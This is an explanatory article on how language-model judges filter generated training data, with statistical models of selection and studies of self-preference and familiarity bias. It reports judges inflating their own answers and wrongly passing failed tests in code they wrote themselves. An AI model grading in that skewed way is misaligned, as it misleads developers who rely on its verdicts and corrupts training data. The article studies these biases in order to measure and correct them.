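# Self-preference and familiarity bias when language-model judges filter generated data

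## How a language-model judge decides which generated examples are kept

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. It can also act as a judge, writing out a score for an answer based on given criteria. Self-preference and familiarity bias are systematic errors in this scoring. A judge with self-preference scores its own writing above equally good writing by other models, and a judge with familiarity bias scores predictable text higher than its quality deserves, whoever wrote it. When developers make training data, the judge's score often determines which examples the next model learns from, so an error in the score can become an error in the data.

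After a first stage of training on ordinary text, a model learns to be useful from examples of instructions with good responses. People do not write enough of these examples, a shortage that *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) attributes to privacy rules, the need for experts and the cost of annotation. Developers therefore have a model, the generator, write examples. Some of what it writes is wrong, and flawed pairs of problem and solution can make the student (the model that trains on them) worse, so developers use a filter, a step that keeps some generated examples and discards the rest. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that for reading comprehension, generated question-answer pairs can improve accuracy substantially when developers filter them instead of using all of them.

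Some generated examples can be filtered without a judge. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which concerns models that carry out tasks in a computer's terminal, includes experiments that keep only the records of a model's work that pass a test. Legal opinions and summaries have no such test. Experts could read every example, but Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that expert assessment is costly, hard to scale and not always consistent, while older automatic measures mostly count the words a text shares with a reference. A language-model judge offers something close to an expert's reading for the cost of running a program.

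### One pipeline from prompt to training set

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models for Chinese law and how they made the training examples. To create the prompts, they took court documents from the last five years, split each into facts, reasoning and decision, and had a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, grade every case from 1 to 5 on how complete and how complex its facts were. They discarded cases graded below 3. A model then wrote tasks from the remaining cases, some asking for the outcome given the facts and others phrased as a litigant or an attorney might phrase them. They also added real questions from online legal-advice platforms.

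The generator then writes candidate answers. To predict a judgment, it works through five stages, from finding the facts to deriving the conclusion, and looks up statutes and precedents along the way. A strong model then rewrites the result, merging the partial lines of reasoning into one coherent argument and removing phrases such as "according to the reference materials", since the student will not have those materials. Language models have therefore both written and edited the example before it is graded.

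Cheap rules go first: they throw out truncated answers, duplicates and text that mixes too much English into the Chinese. After that the judge receives the prompt, the reasoning and the answer together and gives six scores from 1 to 10. They cover the quality of the reasoning, its consistency, the match between reasoning and answer, conciseness, language, and the sample as a whole. "Language" here means fluency and stylistic coherence, including a consistent legal style. If any of the six falls below 7, the sample goes. Writing the scores as $s_1,\dots,s_6$, the filter keeps a sample only if

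$$\min(s_1,\dots,s_6)\ge 7.$$

The examples that pass the filter are combined with general open-source examples into a training set of 500,000 samples, and the student model is trained on it for two epochs.

Because the filter uses the minimum of the six marks rather than their average, it discards an answer with a 6 for language even if every other mark is 10. Style alone can therefore reject an example, though in principle it cannot admit one, because the marks for reasoning must also reach 7. But one judge gives all six marks after reading the same text, and a judge that mistakes fluent reasoning for sound reasoning will raise the reasoning marks too. Li and colleagues themselves warn that fluent output from general models does not reliably amount to legally valid reasoning, and *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) cites earlier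 work in which fluency and faithfulness correlate only weakly. *LegalOne* describes the judge in this step only as a general language model, so it is unclear whether that model also wrote or rewrote the answers it graded.

### The forms of a verdict

A filter can also use a single score. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs, with at least 80% of each answer copied from the source document. Flow Judge, a small off-the-shelf model with 3.8 billion parameters, scores each pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (the answer addresses the query and contains nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive), and the filter keeps pairs that score 4 or more. The wording of the top grade favors direct, concise answers. Patel and colleagues say that in practice the judge also catches malformed instructions and answers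 with no basis in the document.

The same pipeline has a less visible filter at an earlier stage. Llama-3.3 70B wrote roughly the first 100,000 example pairs, and a much smaller model learned from them how to write more. Llama then judged the smaller model's pairs, and the ones it accepted trained the final generator. Llama was therefore grading any stylistic habits that the smaller model had learned from it. The paper does not measure whether this raised the scores.

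The evidence that the final filter helps is mixed. Patel and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of judged and unjudged text from two collections of documents. On MixEval, a test that grades answers against a reference, judging changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.6 percentage points. On MT-Bench-101, where a model grades open-ended answers without a reference, judging raised scores on both collections, from 2.6 to 2.8 and from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 10. In direct comparisons, also graded by a model, the model trained on judged data beat the one trained on unjudged data 61.4% of the time on the larger collection but only 46.5% on the smaller one. Patel and colleagues conclude that the judging stage helps overall. However, the gains are steadier where another language model grades without a reference, and a filter that selects for what models in general score highly would produce much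 the same pattern.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, keep only pairs that get a perfect score of 10 from the judge. Their filter cleans test questions rather than training data, but they adapted its prompt from a toolkit for synthetic data, and one of the criteria is still "value for model learning". The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, awards up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clear language and 3 for usefulness, so losing a single point for clarity removes a pair whose facts are right. The rule shrank one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. Experts had separately reviewed 100 pairs and marked 24 as ill-formed. The filter removed about 71% of those, so roughly seven defective pairs got a perfect score.

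A judge can also answer yes or no to each item of a rubric. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which concerns how much access an AI agent should give to the helper agents it starts, uses GLM-5.2 as such a judge and keeps a record only if it passes every criterion. Of 4,413 records, 2,871 passed. The most common failure was an incorrect or incomplete result (895 cases), but another 385 failed as "unnatural or meta-level", which is partly a matter of style. The researchers also gave 100 random records to GPT-6 Sol, a model from a different developer, and the two judges reached the same decision on 91. They take this as a sign that the choice of judge matters little. That may be true of these two, but judges with the same tastes would also agree, and the figure doesn't separate agreement on errors from agreement on taste.

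In a comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues report research in which models agree with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them, but they warn that a judge may favour an answer for its position or length. Comparisons are also awkward for filtering because one answer wins even if both are bad. Some judge prompts therefore allow a tie, or let the judge mark both answers as good or both as bad.

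With more than two candidates, the judge ranks them or keeps the best of several. Gu and colleagues describe a case from WizardMath, a project on training models in mathematics. ChatGPT and a model called Wizard-E each wrote two to four new versions of an instruction, and Wizard-E then ranked all of them, including its own. The ranking was then used to train another model. A text selected this way only has to beat the other candidates, not meet a fixed standard, so when the candidates are close in quality, a small score bias (the part of a score that does not come from the quality of the text) can decide which one wins.

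That last model was a reward model, which returns a number for a text instead of a written verdict. Developers commonly train reward models on people's choices between answers, but a general language model can also be used as one. The survey of model-generated data mentions Jin and Wang (2024), who used a reward model to score generated question-answer pairs and kept only those it predicted would be most useful for training. In the self-rewarding loops of Yuan and colleagues, a model scores its own outputs. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* cites this work as related to its own filter.

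The share of examples a filter removes varies with the cut-off and the material. A project on German law, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), generated 31,777 question-answer pairs and kept 23,905, removing about a quarter. The rubric filter with GLM-5.2 removed about 35%. In the German project, the reviewing model could only discard pairs, not add or improve them. A filter of that kind can affect the student model only by changing the mix of training examples.

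### Perplexity

Judging is usually one stage among several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the typical ones as the removal of near-duplicates, perplexity filtering, checks of format, and scoring by a judge or reward model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

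$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 0.5, the average negative log-probability is 0.693 and the perplexity is 2. If each token has a probability of 0.1, the average is 2.303 and the perplexity is 10. Loosely, a perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each step was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If half the tokens have probability 0.5 and half 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.5, because the formula averages the logarithms, not the probabilities.

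Li and colleagues also use perplexity as a separate filter, at an earlier stage of training than the one with the six scores. They compute it with a small model, Qwen-3-4B-base, and discard texts above 30, where the typical token has a probability of about 0.03. They report that these texts often contained noise or were poorly suited to the purpose of the training. Below that cut-off, they treat the more surprising legal texts as new knowledge for their model to learn, and the least surprising ones as a stand-in for what it has already seen. High perplexity can come from a broken text or from an unfamiliar fact, so perplexity alone cannot distinguish the two.

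Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another. A perplexity filter applies its criterion openly, using a number that anyone can inspect, whereas a judge with familiarity bias would include a similar criterion in its "quality" score without being asked to.

### Four preferences that look alike

To tell whether a judge favours some text, we need to compare its verdict with a reference verdict on quality, usually called a gold label. The gold label can come from a test, a person or a panel of other models. For example, if a group of lawyers finds several answers to a legal question equally good, their verdict can serve as the gold label.

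Model A shows self-preference if, as judge, it gives its own answer an 8 and an answer from an unrelated model B a 7. It shows family preference if it also gives an 8 to an answer from a smaller model by the same developer, while B's answer stays at 7. A and B, which come from different developers, show shared taste if they both score a model-written answer above a lawyer's, but lawyers judging the same answers do not. Familiarity bias can affect even human-written answers, as when A gives an 8 to a lawyer's answer in stock phrases and a 7 to an equally sound answer, also by a lawyer, in unusual wording.

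*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for generating and filtering data, has a sample configuration in which GPT-4o mini writes the examples and GPT-4o judges them, with a comment in the code that a separate judge "avoids self-leniency". This is strictly true, since the judge didn't write the examples. But both models come from OpenAI, so this setup does not protect against a judge's preference for models from its own family, let alone against shared taste.

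One cannot tell from a single high score whether a judge prefers its own text or predictable text, because a model tends to find its own text predictable. There are three competing explanations. The self-recognition explanation is that a judge can tell its own text from that of others, and that this recognition raises the score. The familiarity explanation is that a judge scores predictable text higher regardless of who wrote it, and its own text is among the most predictable. The third explanation is that much of the measured preference arises because the favoured answers are better, or because of chance and faulty measurement.

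## How a small bias in scores changes the set that is kept

The three explanations give different reasons why a judge scores some texts too high, but under each of them, keeping the highest-scoring examples makes whatever raised the scores more common in the data. Animal and plant breeders have long had a formula for the size of this effect.

### From scores to a shifted average

Write the judge's score for a text as

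$$S = Q + bF + \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the text, $F$ is how familiar it is to the judge (high $F$ means low perplexity) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The number $b$ sets how much a unit of familiarity adds to the score, so a fair judge has $b=0$. Both $Q$ and $F$ have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the pool of candidates, which means that a text with $Q=1$ is better than about 84% of the pool.

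Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the filter keeps the top fraction $p$. Let $z$ be the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average score. The average score of the texts above the cut-off is then

$$i = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

standard deviations above the pool's average, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. Breeders call $i$ the selection intensity. It depends only on the fraction kept, and it is 0.80 for the top half and 1.40 for the top 20%.

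Now take any other trait $T$ of the texts, such as quality, familiarity or length. If $T$ and $S$ are jointly normal, $T$ splits into a part proportional to $S$ and a remainder independent of $S$. Selecting on $S$ raises the first part and leaves the average of the remainder where it was. The average of $T$ among the kept texts therefore rises by

$$\Delta T = i\,\rho\,\sigma_T,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $T$ and the score and $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of $T$. This is a version of the breeder's equation. In the form that Walsh (2020), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, teaches, a breeder chooses parents by some index, such as the average of an animal's siblings, and the hidden genetic value rises by intensity times accuracy times spread. Accuracy is the correlation between the index and the hidden value. In a data filter the judge's score is the index.

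This formula has rarely been applied to generated data. The closest example is *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which studied image generators trained on their own output. It treated a generator setting that controls how strictly an image follows its prompt as a filter on fine detail. A high setting corresponded to keeping the 5% most detailed images, and a low one to keeping the 30% least detailed. With these fractions, the formula tracked how the amount of detail drifted over six rounds of training. But the fractions were a modelling choice, since the generator doesn't discard images, and no judge was involved. The study supports using the formula for generated data, but it doesn't estimate $b$ for a language-model judge.

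### A filter that improves the data and changes its style

Let $Q$ and $F$ be independent, with $b=0.5$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances add up to $1+0.25+0.25=1.5$, so the score has a standard deviation of about 1.22. Its correlation with quality is $1/1.22\approx0.82$, and with familiarity $0.5/1.22\approx0.41$. Keeping the top 20% raises the mean score by 1.40 standard deviations. Multiplying this by each correlation shows that mean quality rises by 1.14 standard deviations and mean familiarity by 0.57.

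With a fair judge ($b=0$), the same filter would have raised quality by 1.25 and left familiarity unchanged. The bias reduces the gain in quality by less than a tenth, but the average kept text is more familiar to the judge than about 72% of the pool. A developer who measured only quality would correctly conclude that the filter works and might never notice the change in style.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the simpler case of a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. Selection pressure divides between the two in proportion to their variances. Here two thirds of it goes to quality, a sixth to familiarity and a sixth to noise. Noise lets in some worse texts with nothing in common, whereas familiarity pushes every kept set in the same direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, make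 a similar distinction for a regression model that learns from filtered synthetic data. Adding synthetic examples reduces part of the model's error but does not remove the part that depends on how biased the verifier is.

In this example, the filter also reduces the variance of quality by about 52% and that of familiarity by about 13%, according to the standard formulas in Dekkers's *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*. The formulas also imply that quality and familiarity, which were unrelated in the pool, have a correlation of about −0.40 among the kept texts, because a familiar text can pass with lower quality. The most familiar kept texts are therefore the weakest on average. A fair judge would leave quality and familiarity unrelated, so a developer with gold labels for a sample of the kept texts could check for bias by looking for this negative correlation.

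Filtering can also change traits that the score doesn't measure, if they are correlated with something it does measure. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines filters that select worked reasoning by how probable a model finds it, which is selection on familiarity without a judge. The selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400. Longer responses had higher average log-probabilities, so length alone should have favored them. The paper attributes the reversal to the length of the individual reasoning steps, which influenced the selection much more strongly.

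### A bonus for the judge's own model

For self-preference, we replace $F$ with a variable that is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge's own model wrote half the pool, another model wrote the other half equally well, and the judge adds 0.2 standard deviations to the score of its own texts. If the filter keeps half of the pool, the cut-off lies midway between the average scores of the two groups. About 54% of the judge's own texts and 46% of the others pass, so its own texts make up about 54% of the kept set.

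Their share grows as the cut tightens, because the ratio between the two bell curves increases towards the upper tail. The table shows both examples at four cut-offs. The middle columns are for the judge with $b=0.5$ standard deviations, and the last column is for the judge with the bonus of 0.2.

| Fraction kept | Selection intensity | Rise in quality | Rise in familiarity | Share of judge's own texts |
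|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 54% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 59% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 63% |

The bonus has almost no effect on average quality. If the score is otherwise exact and the filter keeps the top 10%, the bonus lowers the average quality of the kept texts by about 0.01 standard deviations. The judge's own texts pass at a quality threshold 0.2 standard deviations lower than the others, but most of the texts this lets in are nearly as good as the ones they displace. The loss grows with the bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee that underrates one group of applicants, and show that requiring at least one finalist from that group can, under some conditions, raise the overall quality of the finalists.

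The share of a judge's own texts in the kept set is not enough to establish whether the judge gives them a bonus, because the share also depends on how noisy the scores are. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers two groups of candidates whose scores differ only in how noisy they are. When the filter keeps less than half of the candidates, the group with the less noisy scores is underrepresented. Suppose a judge scores its own texts with a noise of 0.5 and another model's texts with a noise of 1, and gives no bonus to either. If the filter keeps the top 10%, the other model's texts make up about 63% of the kept set, a larger imbalance than the bonus of 0.2 produces at the same cut. A judge that scored its own writing more consistently could therefore have a real self-preference even if its own texts made up half or less of the kept set.

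Real filters also shift the kept set more as the cut tightens, and some do so faster than the normal model predicts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audits pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. In the full pool, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs. A selection method called TracIn, which estimates how much each example would help training, raised this to 41.7% when it kept 90% of the pairs and to 80.6% when it kept 10%. Selection intensity is about nine times as high at 10% as at 90%, but the shift was roughly thirty times as large. Two other methods reached 57.2% and 45.3% when keeping 10%. The audit used a single random seed and no language-model judge, so it illustrates the general effect of tightening a cut but is weak evidence of how strongly a judge would shift a set.

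### When familiar text really is better

So far $Q$ and $F$ have been independent. If clear, conventional writing is also more often correct, they have a positive correlation $r$. With $r=0.5$ and everything else as before, the bias hardly reduces the gain in quality, which is 1.24 with the biased judge and 1.25 with the fair one. Familiarity rises by 0.99 with the biased judge, but it would have risen by 0.63 with the fair judge, just from choosing better texts. Only the remaining 0.36 is due to the bias, so attributing the whole shift to the judge would overstate the bias's effect.

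A bias towards familiar text can even help. If the judge's noise is as large as the spread in quality, a fair judge raises quality by 0.99 and a biased judge with $b=0.5$ raises it by 1.06, because familiarity carries information about quality that is missing from the noisy scores.

The correlation can also be negative, as when the best answers contain facts or phrasing that the judge has rarely seen. With $r=-0.5$ and the original noise, the biased judge raises quality by only 1.05 and leaves the average familiarity of the kept set unchanged, whereas a fair judge would have lowered familiarity by 0.63. Comparing perplexity before and after filtering would not reveal the bias, although it does more damage here than in the other cases. Which case applies probably varies with the kind of text. The finding cited earlier, that fluency and faithfulness correlate only weakly, suggests that $r$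 may be small for faithfulness to a source.

The gains above are for a filter that keeps a fixed fraction of texts, and they do not carry over directly to one that keeps everything above a fixed score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies normally distributed scores whose error is correlated with the true goal, and finds that a positive correlation lowers the expected value of the goal at any given score. In the example, a text that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.67 when $r=0$ and 0.63 when $r=0.5$. This is consistent with the gains above because a positive correlation also spreads the scores out, so the top 20% begins at a higher score.

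### Vetoes and the best of several

In a weighted sum, higher quality can make up for unfamiliar wording. With $b=0.5$, half a standard deviation of quality offsets a full standard deviation of unfamiliarity. A veto rules this out, because one low score is enough to reject a text. In *LegalOne*, for instance, a low mark for language is enough to discard a sample. Breeders call this method independent culling levels, and they reject any animal that falls below the limit on any one trait. Ducrocq and Colleau, in *Optimum truncation points for independent culling level selection*, work out where to set the limits for dairy cattle.

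The effect of a veto depends on how strict it is. Suppose a quality score measures quality exactly, a style score measures familiarity exactly, and the two are independent. A filter that rejects the lowest fifth of texts on style and then keeps the best quarter of the rest on quality keeps 20% overall. Average quality rises by 1.27 standard deviations and average familiarity by 0.35. If the two cutoffs are equally strict and the filter still keeps 20%, each cutoff passes about 45% of the texts, and both averages rise by 0.88. Keeping the best 20% on quality alone would raise average quality by 1.40. So a lenient veto raises average familiarity only a little, although it removes all of the least familiar texts, however good they are.

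Choosing the best of $N$ answers to each prompt selects less strongly than keeping the same fraction of a whole pool, because it keeps one answer for every prompt, even when all the answers are poor. The best of five keeps 20% of the answers with a selection intensity of 1.16, compared with 1.40 for the top 20% of a pool. More importantly, the effect of the bias depends on how much answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose those answers differ only half as much in quality as texts in the whole pool do, but just as much in familiarity. With $b=0.5$ and noise of 0.5, choosing the best of five then raises quality by 0.34 and familiarity by 0.67, about twice as much.

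When a judge compares an answer from its own model with one from an equally good model, the bonus of 0.2 makes it pick its own model's answer about 56% of the time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also treat best-of-$N$ as a choice among independent normal draws, for which the intensity grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If the errors in a score are independent normal noise, quality should keep rising as $N$ grows, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell as selection became more extreme. The paper infers that the errors must have some other distribution or that another mechanism is at work. The normal model is probably a fair guide for a choice among four or eight answers but is likely to be too optimistic for a choice among thousands.

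### When one generator wrote the whole pool

Many pipelines use a single generator. If the judge is the same model, it wrote every candidate, so a bonus for its own writing raises every score by the same amount. A filter that keeps the top 20% then keeps the same texts as it would without the bonus.

With a fixed pass mark, the bonus still matters because it makes the judge more lenient. A mark that would pass 20% of the texts passes about 26% when every score is 0.2 standard deviations too high, and the extra texts are ones that should have narrowly failed. Developers who use fixed marks, such as the 7 out of 10 in *LegalOne*, may therefore get a larger and slightly worse training set from a judge that favours its own output, even though the bonus does not shift the set's style towards any particular model.

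Familiarity bias still affects selection within such a pool. One generator can answer some prompts in stock phrases and others in unusual wording, so its texts differ in perplexity, and a judge with $b>0$ will favour the more predictable ones. The more the texts differ, the more the bias shifts the set. If familiarity varies half as much as in the first example, the average shifts by 0.15 instead of 0.57 on the same scale, a little over a quarter as much.

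In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for the case where people or a reward model choose among a generator's outputs. One round of selection raises the average of a quantity that increases with the reward, by at least an amount proportional to that quantity's variance in the pool. They also show that selection only reweights what the generator already produces. If the chooser picks one of four outputs, no output can become more than four times as common as before.

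A pool from a single generator can therefore help to separate the explanations. If the kept texts are more predictable to the judge than their quality explains, a uniform bonus for authorship cannot be the reason. A bonus that grew with how recognisable each text was could still cause this, so the test would also need to measure recognition.

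## The view that judges recognise and favour their own writing

On this view, a judge recognises from the wording that it wrote a text and therefore gives it a higher score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that judges favour their own answers. Its data were limited and the differences small, so it could not determine whether the judges had the bias.

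*InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for examining evaluation results, reanalyses the judgments released with that work. GPT-4 agreed closely with the human experts on most answers but seemed to prefer its own model's answers, a bias the paper calls slight. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports the same tendency in judges that handle images as well as text, based on the average scores that judges gave to three models' answers. The averages would be the same if a judge's own model had written better answers.

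### Recognition and preference in news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the main evidence that recognition causes the preference. The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections with human summaries, XSUM (one sentence per article) and CNN/DailyMail (three or four lines of highlights). Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised the articles, and the researchers matched the punctuation and capitalisation of these summaries to the human ones. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results come from much weaker judges than those available in 2026.

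Panickssery and colleagues then showed each model an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option and averaged it over both orders of presentation, because GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

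GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better than chance overall, though Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart only from human ones. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly against the human ones. No human rated the summaries, but the preferences of two models can be checked against each other. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 would give its own 0.3 if it agreed. For each pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1, so on some articles both models preferred their own summary.

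The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a narrow task) to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with recognition, and training on one collection of articles had much the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

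Fine-tuning of any kind might have produced this pattern, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer at random, or always to answer "1". These models fell on the same line. The training might also have made the models better writers, which would justify a stronger preference, but the judges did not generally favour the new summaries over the old ones. Their average preference for the new ones was 0.46, slightly below even. The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then favoured whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, and with Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference.

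Panickssery and colleagues describe this as evidence for a causal link, not proof. They didn't control for the quality of the summaries, and later work with stricter baselines finds a smaller preference. Both questions also told the model to reply with only "1" or "2" about a pair of summaries, so a model trained to choose its own summary in answer to one may carry the habit over to the other. This could also explain why the control models fall on the line, since a model that has learned to pick the longer summary might do so whichever question it is asked, which would move both scores together.

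The results for single pairs of summaries are also mixed. If a judge prefers a summary because it recognises its own writing, its confidence that it wrote the summary should track its confidence that the summary is better, and more closely as recognition improves. Panickssery and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's $\tau$ on XSUM rose from 0.41 to 0.74, but Llama 2's fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

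### Criteria that a program can check

One way to control for quality is to use objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models from five families write answers and judge all of them against yes-or-no criteria. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems, where each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test.

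They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge nevertheless marked them as met. If $O(J,G)$ is that rate for judge $J$ on answers by generator $G$, the measure of self-preference is

$$R(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated generators } G}.$$

A lenient judge wrongly passes failed criteria at a high rate whichever model wrote the answer, so leniency alone leaves $R$ at 1. A value of 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the answer is its own.

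On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found the ratio statistically significant for only two of them. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failed criteria, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where eight judges were clearly above 1. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

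| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high mainly because it catches almost every failure in other models' code. A strong coding model also makes subtler mistakes, which any judge would miss more often. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and in the easiest group it never wrongly passed its own code. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests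 that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

These controls show that GPT-5 is unusually bad at finding its own errors, but a judge can miss its own errors even if it does not recognise the code as its own. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code is likely to misread it again when it checks the code. The difficulty ratings come from all the judges, so they do not capture which mistakes are especially hard for GPT-5 to find.

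HealthBench, the third benchmark, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that are often subjective, such as tone. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B overscored its own answers by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by nearly 5. Shifts of that size could change which of two leading models comes first. But the 11-point shift came from the least accurate judge on this benchmark, and several judges were harsher on their own answers than on others', including Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71. When they pooled all the judges in one regression, the overall effect of judging one's own answer was indistinguishable from zero, because the opposing biases cancelled out.

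The study's best evidence for recognition comes from the nine open-weight judges. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then computed the ratio separately for answers it claimed and those it did not. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. The figures were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, where the difference is within the margin of error. The split fits the recognition view well if a "yes" is a sign of recognition. But a judge that says "yes" to any code it believes is correct would produce the same split, because it would also pass that code.

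Among the same nine judges, the bias was much stronger when they compared two answers than when they scored one or checked it against criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it appears beside another model's. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason on IFEval did not reduce its bias.

### The same answers before eight judges

Researchers can also control for quality by having different judges assess the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions submitted by physicians, and each ranked all eight anonymised answers to every question, presented in random order. The main measure is the average rank an answer received from the seven other judges minus the rank its own model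 gave it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the difference is +2. Writing excellent answers does not by itself raise a model's score, because the other judges rank those answers highly too.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The difference was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. Counting how often judges rank their own answers first can miss this preference. The Qwen judges' answers were the weakest of the eight, and they seldom ranked them first, but they still placed them higher than the other judges did. In a second experiment with simulated consultations between a physician and a patient, the average difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

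The size of the bias depends on whether judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A filter with a fixed pass mark uses scores, so Terra could be strict with its own answers in such a filter despite its apparent self-preference in ranking. The other judges' assessments are the only standard of quality here because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete.

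Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions, this time naming the model that wrote each answer. If recognition drives the bias, the names should strengthen it, at least in judges that recognise their own text imperfectly. Instead, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The researchers therefore describe it as an affinity for a model's own output, perhaps for its style or the kinds of evidence it uses. A defender of the recognition view could reply that judges favour their own answers less when the conflict of interest is obvious, but that would require judges to have been able to recognise their own answers in the main experiment, where the names were hidden.

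### Whether judges can tell

Direct tests suggest that most models cannot reliably recognise their own writing. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves later. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose, and each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company.

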